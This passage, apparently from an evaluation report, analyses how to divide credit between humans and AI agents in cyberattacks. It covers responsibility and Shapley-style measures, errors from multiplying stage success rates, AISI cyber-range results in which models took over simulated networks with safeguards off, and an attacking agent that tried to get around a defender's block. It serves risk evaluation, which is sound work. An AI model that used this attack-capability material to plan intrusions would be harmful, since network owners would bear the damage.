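Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure of responsibility that falls when there is a backup but doesn't drop to zero. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters' degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and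 each voter's degree is 1/6.

| Ways to reach the file server | Probability that the agent was necessary | Agent's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's | 100% | 1 |
| The agent's and one reliable backup | 0% | 1/2 |
| The agent's and two reliable backups | 0% | 1/3 |

If there was no other way into the network and no other way to take the data out, the human's two contributions also have a degree of 1 each, so these numbers are not shares either.

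The result can depend on details of the model. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy never misses, so Suzy's degree of responsibility seems to be 1/2. But if the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, an analyst can hold fixed the fact that Billy's did not, and Suzy's degree becomes 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that holding this fixed may be unreasonable, because it requires Billy to miss. Ruling it out brings the degree back to 1/2. An investigator could likewise hold fixed the fact that nobody used the password, which would make the backup irrelevant. That would defeat the purpose of the measure, so 1/2 is the better answer.

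Investigators will rarely know whether a backup would have worked. If there is a 30% chance that the password was still valid, the agent's expected degree of responsibility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85. Chockler and Halpern use a similar average to define a "degree of blame", but they base the probabilities on what the actor believed, or should have believed, before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows who has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, the developers of public attack frameworks may be highly responsible for an intrusion in this technical sense but have little blame for it, because they had no reason to expect it.

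Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that an unused backup can't reduce the credit if the rule meets two conditions. The shares must add up to the value of the result, and overlapping contributions must not earn extra credit when the rule considers them together. Averaging over orders meets both conditions, so an evaluator who uses it can't also lower the agent's credit because of a route that nobody took. The theorem doesn't apply to the degree of responsibility because its values don't have to add up to any fixed total.

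The password can affect credit only through each arrangement's success rate, which the theorem takes as given. Doron-Arad and Mossel point out that evaluators may still use hypothetical alternatives to work out those rates. If the testers give the human the spare password when they measure the human's lateral movement, the human's success rate rises above 10% and the agent's credit falls. The decision about backups is then part of the test design, and the evaluator should state it there.

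### Google DeepMind's shares of cost

Google DeepMind has compared the phases of real attacks by cost instead of by success. Rodriguez and colleagues chose 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, the SolarWinds compromise and the Equifax breach. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers priced the work at a salary of $500,000 a year. They counted any phase that needed at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck.

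| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

The costs of the stages add up, whereas their success rates multiply, so cost shares total about 100% without any averaging over orders. Cost shares also improve on counting stages. If an agent does only the last of the seven stages, actions on objectives, counting stages gives it a 14% share, while cost gives it 17.6%. That average depends heavily on SolarWinds, and without that case it falls to 11%.

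A stage can be expensive even if attackers rarely fail at it. An attacker might work for months on malicious code that then works every time, or fail often at a step that takes an afternoon. If an AI system eliminated the cost of weaponization and changed nothing else, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks, assuming weaponization made up its average share of an attack's cost. Each attack would have the same chance of success as before.

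Google DeepMind's interest in costs comes from what Rodriguez and colleagues call the cost collapse argument. It holds that some stages are so expensive that only well-resourced groups can mount complex attacks, and that the main danger is AI making those stages cheap. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) accordingly describes the bottlenecks as places where AI could disrupt the traditional costs of an attack. The percentages therefore indicate where an AI system *could* earn a lot of credit, not how much any system has earned. They may also be a poor guide to novices, who might be unable to complete a different phase however much they spent.

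### SaferAI's shares of uplift

SaferAI's attribution starts from a world without AI, so it assigns the whole change in risk to AI, just as the agent got credit for the whole gain when the baseline was the human alone. To find where AI helped, Murray and colleagues first divide the change among the four quantities that their models multiply (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage). They average each quantity's contribution, on a logarithmic scale, over every order in which the quantities could be changed. For a product, this gives the log shares described above.

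When some quantities fall, Murray and colleagues divide each logarithm by the sum of the logarithms' absolute values. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers but reduces the damage per attack by a fifth, total risk rises by 60%, and the shares are +76% and −24%. This means that 76% of all the movement, up or down, came from the number of attackers, not that 76% of the increase in risk did.

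For the AI models of October 2025, none of the four quantities dominated across SaferAI's nine scenarios. The quantity that mattered most in one scenario could be unimportant or negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, which the simulated experts who supplied most of the estimates attributed to the greater risk of attracting the police and a shortage of infrastructure. In the scenario of a state stealing weapons designs, all four quantities fell.

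Murray and colleagues then split the probability of success among ATT&CK tactics. Execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation had more influence than the rest, though the executive summary names only execution, impact and initial access. Even these tactics' influence was inconsistent across scenarios. Initial access, for example, was among the most important tactics in many scenarios but had a negative share in others.

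Murray and colleagues trace many of the negative shares to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This lowered the averages even when the reasons given described little or no change, so the negative shares are probably not a finding about AI. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

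The list of five tactics also partly reflects how SaferAI set up the problem. A tactic that already succeeds 85% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.18 at most, while one that succeeds half the time can double, so tactics with the lowest starting rates can get the largest log shares. To save the experts' time, SaferAI didn't ask for new estimates where the baseline was 85% or higher. In the small-business ransomware scenario, that rule excludes discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration, which leaves the same five tactics that ranked highest overall.

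The same scenario fixes the chance of success at 100% for reconnaissance and resource development, so neither stage can get any credit for raising it. These are roughly the stages that Google DeepMind's experts found most expensive, with reconnaissance and weaponization together making up 55% of the cost of an average attack. An AI system that helped only with those two stages could make an attack much cheaper and still get no credit under SaferAI's division by tactic.

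## Why stage success rates measured separately do not multiply

Every rule for dividing credit starts from success rates, which evaluators often get by testing the stages separately or asking experts about them one at a time. Multiplying these rates can give an end-to-end rate that is several times too low or too high, even if each one is accurate. The chain rule requires each stage's success rate among attempts that passed every earlier stage, and those attempts are rarely a fair sample of all attempts.

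### Soft and hard targets

A hypothetical agent attacks an even mix of soft targets, which have weak defences throughout, and hard ones. It passes each of three stages 90% of the time on soft targets and 30% of the time on hard ones. Evaluators who test any one stage in isolation on the same mix will measure a 60% success rate. Multiplying that rate across the three stages gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, but the true end-to-end rate is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, or 37.8%.

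The table follows 2,000 attempts through the chain.

| | Soft targets left | Hard targets left | Total left | Success rate among attempts that reached the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | |
| After stage 1 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 60% |
| After stage 2 | 810 | 90 | 900 | 75% |
| After stage 3 | 729 | 27 | 756 | 84% |

Most attempts on hard targets fail early, so by the third stage 90% of the remaining targets are soft. The conditional success rates therefore rise from 60% to 84%, although the agent is no better at the later stages. Their product is the correct overall success rate (0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.378). A weak defence is a shared cause, a factor that raises or lowers success at several stages at once. The operator's skill can be another.

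The error grows with the length of the chain. With ten stages instead of three, multiplying the isolated rates gives 0.6%, while the true rate is 17%.

If a human with exactly the agent's abilities does the third stage, the human's logged success rate will be 84%, compared with the agent's 60% and 75% at the earlier stages. Tested at the third stage on the original mix of targets, the human would succeed 60% of the time, just like the agent, so the logged rates may lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the human was the stronger partner.

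Shared causes can distort removal losses too. Suppose the agent does all three stages, and evaluators then give the second to a human who succeeds 60% of the time on soft and hard targets alike. The agent's isolated rate at that stage is also 60%, so multiplication predicts no change. But end-to-end success falls from 37.8% to 27%, a removal loss of 29%, because the agent's second-stage successes come mostly on soft targets, where the other stages also tend to succeed, while more of the human's come on hard targets, where the intrusion will probably fail anyway.

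Multiplying success rates gives too high a figure when factors that help at one stage hurt at another. For example, a company that lets staff log in from anywhere may be easy to break into, but it may keep its valuable data with a specialist firm that guards it well. Suppose half the targets have success rates of 90% for getting in and 30% for taking the data, and the other half have rates of 30% and 90%. Measured separately, each stage has an average success rate of 60%. Multiplying these averages gives 36%, but the true rate of success at both stages is 27%.

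### Retries, other routes and errors that breed errors

A stage test may allow only one try, while a real attacker who fails can often try again. If a stage succeeds half the time, the chance of at least one success in three independent tries is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. For a chain of three such stages, allowing three tries at each stage raises the end-to-end success rate from 12.5% to 67%.

Tries on the same target are rarely independent, though. Three independent tries at 60% each would produce at least one success 93.6% of the time, but with the mix of soft and hard targets the figure is 82.8%. An attacker who has just failed is probably facing a hard target and is likely to fail again. Variation in target difficulty therefore raises the success rate of a chain of stages above what independence would give, and lowers the success rate of a series of retries.

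Evaluators comparing a human with an agent also have to decide how many tries each one gets. A human who succeeds 70% of the time but has time for only one try is less likely to complete the stage than an agent that succeeds 50% of the time and gets three independent tries.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models kept making progress on a simulated attack as the budget rose to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Some of the extra budget presumably went on retries and some on longer plans, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of either.

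Multiplying the stage success rates also gives too low a figure when an attacker can take other routes. In the earlier comparison of milestone estimates with full runs, agents often succeeded by a route the evaluators hadn't listed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common minimum thresholds across AI companies, uses the OR formula to combine two ways into a network, phishing and exploiting a software flaw. Shared causes distort this calculation as they do the one for retries. If half the targets are soft and half are hard, and each route works 90% of the time on soft targets and 30% on hard ones, the formula gives 84%, but the true figure is 75%.

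Errors can push the result in the other direction. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total, a long task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, and the models then made more mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

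Adding numbers is very different from attacking a network, but the result suggests that tests starting each stage from a clean checkpoint may overstate how often full runs succeed. If the success rate falls by two percentage points with each stage, from 90% at the first to 72% at the tenth, 12% of full runs succeed, compared with 35% at a steady 90%.

Shared causes, retries and alternative routes usually make the product of separately measured stage success rates too low, while accumulating errors make it too high. Evaluators therefore can't correct the product by always adjusting it in the same direction.

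### AISI's practice networks

Evaluators can avoid multiplying stage success rates by testing agents on full runs. AISI does this on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a long attack by itself. The best-known range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

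In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, half its success rate on The Last Ones.

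By the summer, many more models could complete The Last Ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, which completed the range in 1 of 10 runs. In earlier tests, the two best models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs.

AISI's newest result, from 1 December 2026, is on a harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

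Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route, so the models had to find their own. Nobody could have predicted their success by multiplying the success rates for each step of an intended route. The result still has limits. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All 12 runs were also on one network. In the example of soft and hard targets, repeated runs on a single target would show a success rate of either 73% or 3%, both far from the 38% across the mix.

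### Whether all 32 steps are equally hard

In the simplest model of a long attack, every step has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before. If an agent completes all 32 steps in 3 runs out of 10, the chance per step is the 32nd root of 0.3, or 0.963. Raising that chance slightly, to 0.984, would double the completion rate to 60%.

The model also predicts how far the average run gets. With r for the chance per step, the expected number of steps completed is

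r + r² + … + r³² = r(1 − r³²) / (1 − r) ≈ 18

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run in the April test. The three completed runs account for 96 of its 220 or so steps, so the seven failed runs averaged nearly 18 steps each. If every step were equally hard, the failed runs would be expected to average about 12, so they seem to have got further before stopping than equal difficulty would predict.

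Kimi K3's result supports the same conclusion. If every step were equally reliable, one completion in ten runs would imply a 0.931 chance of success per step and an average of 12 steps completed, but CAISI reports an average of 17. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps without completing the range. With equally reliable steps, an agent with that average would complete about 22% of runs and would have only a 9% chance of failing ten in a row.

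One explanation is that a few steps are much harder than the rest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a result like this doesn't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan.

The credit due for human help depends heavily on whether failures are concentrated at one step or spread evenly. An agent that always completes the first 18 of 32 steps, passes the 19th 30% of the time, and never fails after that would complete 30% of runs and average 22 steps, much like Mythos Preview in April. A human who did the 19th step for it would raise its completion rate to 100%. If all 32 steps were equally reliable and the agent still completed 30% of runs, a human who did any one step perfectly would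 raise the rate to only 31%.

Ten runs are too few to choose between these models. If every step had a 0.963 chance, the average over ten runs would typically be off by nearly four steps, about the difference between 18 and 22. The completion rates are just as uncertain. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each result, roughly the range of true rates that the result doesn't rule out.

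| Completed runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

Even the improvement from 3 completions to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and completed 9 of their 20 combined runs, a split at least that uneven would happen 37% of the time.

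Anterola and colleagues want extra safeguards to apply to a model when its completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. To stop the decision from depending on one lucky run, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they use is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky completion in ten runs would still trigger the safeguards. Requiring a lower end above 5%, for example, would take at least three completions in ten.

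More runs would help and need not be expensive. Measuring a rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 runs. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 90 runs would cost less than $8,000, although newer models may cost more.

### The sevenfold gap

Anterola and colleagues also multiply stage estimates for the kind of attack that The Last Ones simulates. They take the estimates from SaferAI's small-business ransomware scenario but leave out the discovery and command-and-control stages, so their product is 8.4% instead of SaferAI's 6.4%. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 60% of its runs, about seven times the 8.4% estimate. They call the two figures estimates of "the same quantity, the full-chain completion rate" and leave the gap as an open question.

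They estimate that public access to such a model would add $18 billion a year in harm from the two types of attack to which they apply the 60%. Using 8.4% instead would reduce that estimate to $2.5 billion.

Luck is not a plausible explanation, because an agent with a true rate of 8.4% would complete six or more runs out of ten only about once in 18,000 such tests. Correlation between stages can't easily explain the whole gap either. Anterola and colleagues say they neglect it, but they also define each stage's rate as conditional on all the earlier stages, and the product of such rates would need no correction. Even if the rates are for stages in isolation, correlation could not raise the total above 50%, because an attacker can't complete the whole chain more often than its hardest stage, which is execution at 50%.

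A better explanation is that the two figures measure different things.

| | Stage estimates (8.4%) | Range runs (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal group without AI | Claude Mythos Preview working by itself |
| Targets | Small businesses with a vulnerable web application | One simulated company network with a planted route |
| Defences | Those of real businesses | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts |
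| Starting point | Outside the network | Inside the network |
| Goal | Stealing data and encrypting files for ransom | Taking over the network |
| Retries | Unclear | As many as the token budget allows |

The first row is the most important. SaferAI's figures describe criminals *without* AI help, so Anterola and colleagues are comparing human criminals with an AI agent. The best completion rate on The Last Ones rose from zero to 60% between February and May 2026 because the models improved, which would not change an estimate for criminals without AI.

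The 8.4% should be compared with another estimate that excludes AI. In the paper's harm calculation, Anterola and colleagues give criminals a 50% chance of success at this type of attack without AI. That is six times the 8.4%, and the gap is harder to explain away. But they chose the 50%, along with other figures, to make the total harm from all types of attack match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year, so it isn't independent evidence that the stage estimates are too low.

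A different starting point and retries could account for most of the original gap without any AI. An attacker who begins inside the network doesn't need initial access, which has a 60% success rate, and dropping that stage raises the product from 8.4% to 14%. A second, independent try at each of the other six stages would raise it to 56%. Retries may not explain the gap, though, because the stage estimates may already allow criminals several tries, and a failed try may alert the defenders. Still, a sevenfold difference can come entirely from the conditions of the attempt, so evaluators can't treat it as a measure of what AI adds.

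Anterola and colleagues acknowledge part of the mismatch in their limitations section, where they say the stage figures come from a ransomware scenario and call the total a placeholder until experts estimate the stages of a network takeover. This is hard to reconcile with treating the 8.4% and the 60% as two estimates of one quantity. They are right not to use the 8.4% in their harm calculation, but the 60% is also a problem there because it comes from a network without defenders and they apply it to attacks on real companies.

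### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability, multiplying the probabilities, and trusting the small number that results. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage implied about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it the next year.

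Yudkowsky thinks multiplying stage probabilities gives too low a result for several reasons. People don't raise their estimates for later stages enough to account for what success at the earlier ones would reveal. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than forecasters thought at the start, just as a target that has failed to stop an attacker twice is probably poorly defended. People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, and they forget that the outcome can happen without some of the listed stages.

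The stage estimates for ransomware show how easily the number of stages listed can change the product. Dropping two stages, discovery and command-and-control, raised it from 6.4% to 8.4%, although an attacker still has to complete both. Splitting a stage can lower the product. If one expert gives lateral movement 65%, and another gives 75% each to finding the next machine and getting into it, the second expert's answers multiply to 56%, even though the two experts may agree on how hard lateral movement is.

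The chain rule is exact, but Yudkowsky objects to how people estimate the probabilities they put into it. Guessing the total directly can also lead to errors. In experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people often rated a detailed story as more probable than a less detailed version of it, even though adding details can't make a story more probable. Someone asked for the chance of a vividly described intrusion may guess too high for the same reason.

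The best reason to list the stages explicitly is to show where analysts disagree. If one analyst puts an intrusion's overall chance of success at 8% and another puts it at 60%, they can't tell from those totals why they differ. By comparing their estimates for each stage, they can discover that one was imagining a criminal outside the network and the other an AI agent already inside it.

Splitting an intrusion into stages also shows how much a disagreement matters. SaferAI's experts expected AI to help most with initial access and execution, whereas AISI's tests found that lateral movement and exfiltration were the bottlenecks on The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues therefore varied the figure for lateral movement from 50% to 80% and the figure for exfiltration from 70% to 95%. The total ranged only from about 5% to 12%. Better estimates of these two stages would be useful, but they would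 still leave a fivefold gap.

Evaluators can get this benefit without trusting the product of the stage estimates. They can ask experts for the total before showing them the stages. Then, when asking for each stage's success rate, they can remind the experts what the attacker has already done, such as getting into this network and gaining higher permissions, and ask what that suggests about the network's defences. If an expert's stage estimates multiply to 8% but their total was 40%, the answers contradict each other and the expert has to revise at least one. A direct estimate of the total alone would not have revealed the contradiction.

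## When early work changes the chance of later success

An expert who knows only that an attacker has got into a network doesn't know how well placed the attacker is. One attacker may have an administrator's account and a good idea of where the data is, while another may have a guest account and have already set off an alarm. A stage table marks initial access as passed in both cases.

The position is what an earlier stage leaves for later ones: access, credentials, knowledge, and traces that defenders may detect. It is partly the work of whoever carried out the earlier stage, unlike a shared cause, such as a weakly defended target, which exists before the attack begins. That party should get the credit for a good position, but dividing credit by stage success rates often gives it to someone else.

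### Strong and weak positions

Suppose an intrusion has two stages, and a human and an agent each pass the first in 80% of attempts. The human gains a strong position in 50% of attempts and a weak one in 30%. The agent gains a strong position in 10% and a weak one in 70%. The agent does the second stage no matter who passed the first, and completes it 90% of the time from a strong position and 30% from a weak one.

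Human start: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54

Agent start: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.30

A table of stage success rates leaves out the positions.

| Who does stage 1 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 (always the agent) | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.54 |
| Agent | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

The agent is equally able in both rows, so the extra 24 percentage points in the top row come entirely from the human's work at the first stage. A reader will credit them to the agent, because the rows look equal at the first stage and the top row looks much better at the second. This happens even though every number in the table is correct and the rows multiply as the chain rule requires.

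The rules for dividing credit go wrong in the same way when applied to this table. Log shares give the second stage 100% of the gain. Someone who compares only the two first-stage rates will predict that replacing the human with the agent in that stage changes nothing, but it would cut success from 54% to 30%, a removal loss of 44%.

Checkpoint tests don't solve the problem by themselves. If the testers prepare a strong position, they will measure 90% at the second stage and predict 72% end-to-end success for both arrangements. If they prepare a weak one, they will predict 24% for both. They need to test from each kind of position and also find out how often each party reaches it. The general formula is

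P(success) = Σ P(z | a) × P(stage 2 succeeds | z, b)

Here a is whoever does stage 1, b is whoever does stage 2, z is a position, and Σ is the sum over all positions. Failure at stage 1 can count as one more position, from which the chance of success is zero.

The formula can show progress that pass rates miss. If a new version of the agent gained a strong position in 30% of attempts and a weak one in 50%, its first-stage rate would still be 80%, but its end-to-end rate would rise from 30% to 42%.

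How much a strong position helps also depends on who takes over. A human who completes the second stage 60% of the time from either position would finish 48% of attempts, whether a human or the agent did the first stage. This person would gain nothing from the human's better start, which adds 24 points to the agent's success rate.

### Direct and carried effects

Researchers who study causes have a standard way to separate these influences. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots, so it may lower the risk too. The indirect effect is the part that passes through an intermediate variable, here pregnancy, and the direct effect is the part that doesn't.

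For an intrusion, the intermediate variable is the position, and "carried effect" is a good name for the indirect one. To calculate it, an evaluator changes the mix of positions from the agent's to the human's and leaves everything else as it was after an agent start:

Carried effect = (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.9 + (0.3 − 0.7) × 0.3 = 0.24

That is the entire difference between the two arrangements. The direct effect is zero because the agent's chance of success from a given position doesn't depend on who reached it.

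An agent's chance of success at a later stage often depends on who did the earlier work. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of succeeding from a weak position when it has only a human's notes on the first stage. If it did the first stage itself, it remembers what it tried, and its chance rises to 50%. Combining the two sets of positions (those the human reaches and those the agent reaches) with the two kinds of knowledge (notes and memory) gives four success rates.

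| | Agent remembers stage 1 | Agent has only notes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mix of positions | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Human's mix of positions | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Replacing the agent with the human at stage 1 now raises success by 10 points, from 44% to 54%. The carried effect is +16 points (44% to 60%) and the direct effect is −14 (44% to 30%), which add up to 2 points instead of 10. They don't add up to 10 because the loss of memory lowers success only in weak positions, and the human leaves fewer of those. The loss lowers success by 14 points with the agent's positions but by only 6 with the human's (60% to 54%).

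Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the carried effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change. Here the reverse change, going back from notes to memory while keeping the human's positions, adds 6 points, so the total is 16 − 6 = 10. The split between carried and direct effects depends on order, just as credit does when evaluators replace stages one at a time. Evaluators can again average the two orders, which gives +20 for the carried effect and −10 for the direct one.

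Which effects count as direct depends on how fully the evaluator describes the position. If the description included what the agent knows, the loss of memory would be part of the carried effect instead. A large direct effect therefore suggests that the description is missing something important.

Estimating carried effects from logs also requires strong assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the main ones amount to treating both the first party and the position as random, once the evaluator has adjusted for the recorded circumstances. Suppose instead that half the targets are soft, and that the agent completes the second stage 90% of the time on soft targets and 30% on hard ones, whatever its position. If the human gains a strong position on every soft target and a weak one on 60% of the hard ones, the logs will look exactly like those in the original example.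 The formula would then predict 30% success after an agent start. But if the agent got into the same targets as the human, it would succeed 54% of the time, because position has no effect on its success.

Evaluators can rule this out by saving strong and weak positions on the same practice network and starting the agent from each. They can restore each saved position as often as they like. Medical researchers can't do the same with patients. As Pearl points out, finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment requires treating that patient, who then no longer counts as untreated.

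### Traces that defenders notice later

An early stage can gain access but also make later stages less likely to succeed. Suppose a fast method passes the first stage 90% of the time but sets off an alarm in half of its successes, while a slow method passes 70% of the time and sets off an alarm in a tenth of its successes. The rest of the intrusion succeeds 60% of the time without an alarm and 10% of the time with one.

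Fast: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.315

Slow: 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.385

The fast method is better at the first stage but worse overall. On a practice network with no defenders, where alarms have no consequences, it would look better on both measures (54% against 42%).

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacking agent on practice networks with and without a defending agent. On a network representing a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took over 16 machines without a defender, in about 48 hours of work across several sessions. With a defender, the attacker's early scans reached the outer mail servers, but the defender had picked up 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes and shut the attacker out by 48 minutes. The attacker spent six more hours trying to get around the block and took over no machines.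 The researchers' table of the attack still marks the scanning as a success.

The evidence that the noisy scanning caused the attacker's failure is weak. The defender had a 30-minute head start and used it to strengthen the network. The attacker also took no machines in a second run, against a smaller defending model that put most of its protections in the wrong places. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to protections the network already had, such as strong passwords. The defended runs were also much shorter than the undefended sessions combined, and the shortest undefended session, at just over four hours, yielded only three machines.

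Tests on their other network, modelled on a technology company, show that detection matters only if the defender responds effectively. The smaller defending model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, and the larger one after about two hours. Yet the attacker took 11 machines in under five hours against the smaller model, much as it did with no defender, and only 6 in twelve hours against the larger one, which had changed the passwords. How much early traces reduce the chance of later success therefore depends on the defender as well as on the party that left them.

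Traces can also shift the blame for a failure. If an agent scans noisily for half an hour before handing over to a human, and the defenders need 48 minutes to react, the block will come during the human's stage. The log will record a success for the agent and a failure for the human, even though the agent's scanning prompted the block.

### Knowledge lost at the handoff

When one party takes over from another, it usually inherits all of the access but only some of the knowledge. *Handoff Debt* (2026) measures how this loss of knowledge affects work on ordinary programming tasks. One AI agent starts a task, and another takes over partway through. Every successor gets the same files, but only some also get a record of what the first agent did. In a check with repeated runs, having a record reduced the median number of logged agent events by 43 to 59%, depending on the kind of record. Because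 the files were identical, the reduction comes only from the knowledge in the record.

Good notes may not fully solve the problem. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) argues that notes carry the writer's conclusions but omit observations the writer didn't yet know were important. A human who breaks into a network might leave an unfamiliar machine name out of the notes because it seemed unimportant, even though it would have explained something the agent found an hour later. The paper recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

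It also warns that completion rates understate the loss from a handoff. If a model rarely reaches the goal with or without a handoff, its success rate barely changes, and the loss appears only in its partial scores. In an intrusion on an undefended network, a successor that eventually works everything out again will succeed just as often, but on a defended one the extra activity gives defenders more time and more traces.

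To assign responsibility for a failed handoff, evaluators could borrow a scheme from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can build other AI agents. In this benchmark, a coordinating agent delegates the coding to sub-agents. The scheme separates cases where the coordinator had necessary information but didn't pass it on, where the coordinator never obtained it, and where the sub-agent had it and still made a mistake. A stage table for an intrusion would record all three as failures by the party that took over, although only the third clearly is.

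On one task, products scored 0.18 on average when the coordinator did not pass on information it had, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because coordinators are more likely to leave out information when a job is already going badly. Neither this benchmark nor the two handoff papers involved intrusions or human operators, so their numbers are only a rough guide to what a person and an agent would lose in an intrusion.

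### RAND's retest and the leftover progress

Sometimes nobody plans the handoff. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* described a trial in which people mostly struggled with hacking challenges, even with AI help. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a retest published by RAND in June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

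The people running the test used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only to work around processes that had hung. That help may have been necessary to finish some runs, so its removal loss could be large. But a novice could have provided it, so it hardly counts as a human contribution in a misuse assessment. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges.

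They also saw one model use progress that another model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. In the two-stage example, an agent working from scratch succeeds 30% of the time, but one that finds a strong position already in place succeeds 90% of the time. An evaluator who didn't know about this head start would conclude that the second agent was three times as good as the first. Testers can avoid this error by restoring the target before every run.

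Investigators of real intrusions can't do that. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents may exploit systems whose owners never fully cleaned up after an earlier attack, and that this will make attribution harder. The earlier intruder may have done the hardest part months before and have no connection to the later one. A table with columns for "human" and "agent" has no place for that work, so it needs a row for the attacker's starting position.

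RAND's challenges used passive targets, so the results show how quickly agents can get through the challenges, but not whether the agents would leave enough traces to be caught. The researchers call for tests with active defenders.

### Following one party's effect through the other's decisions

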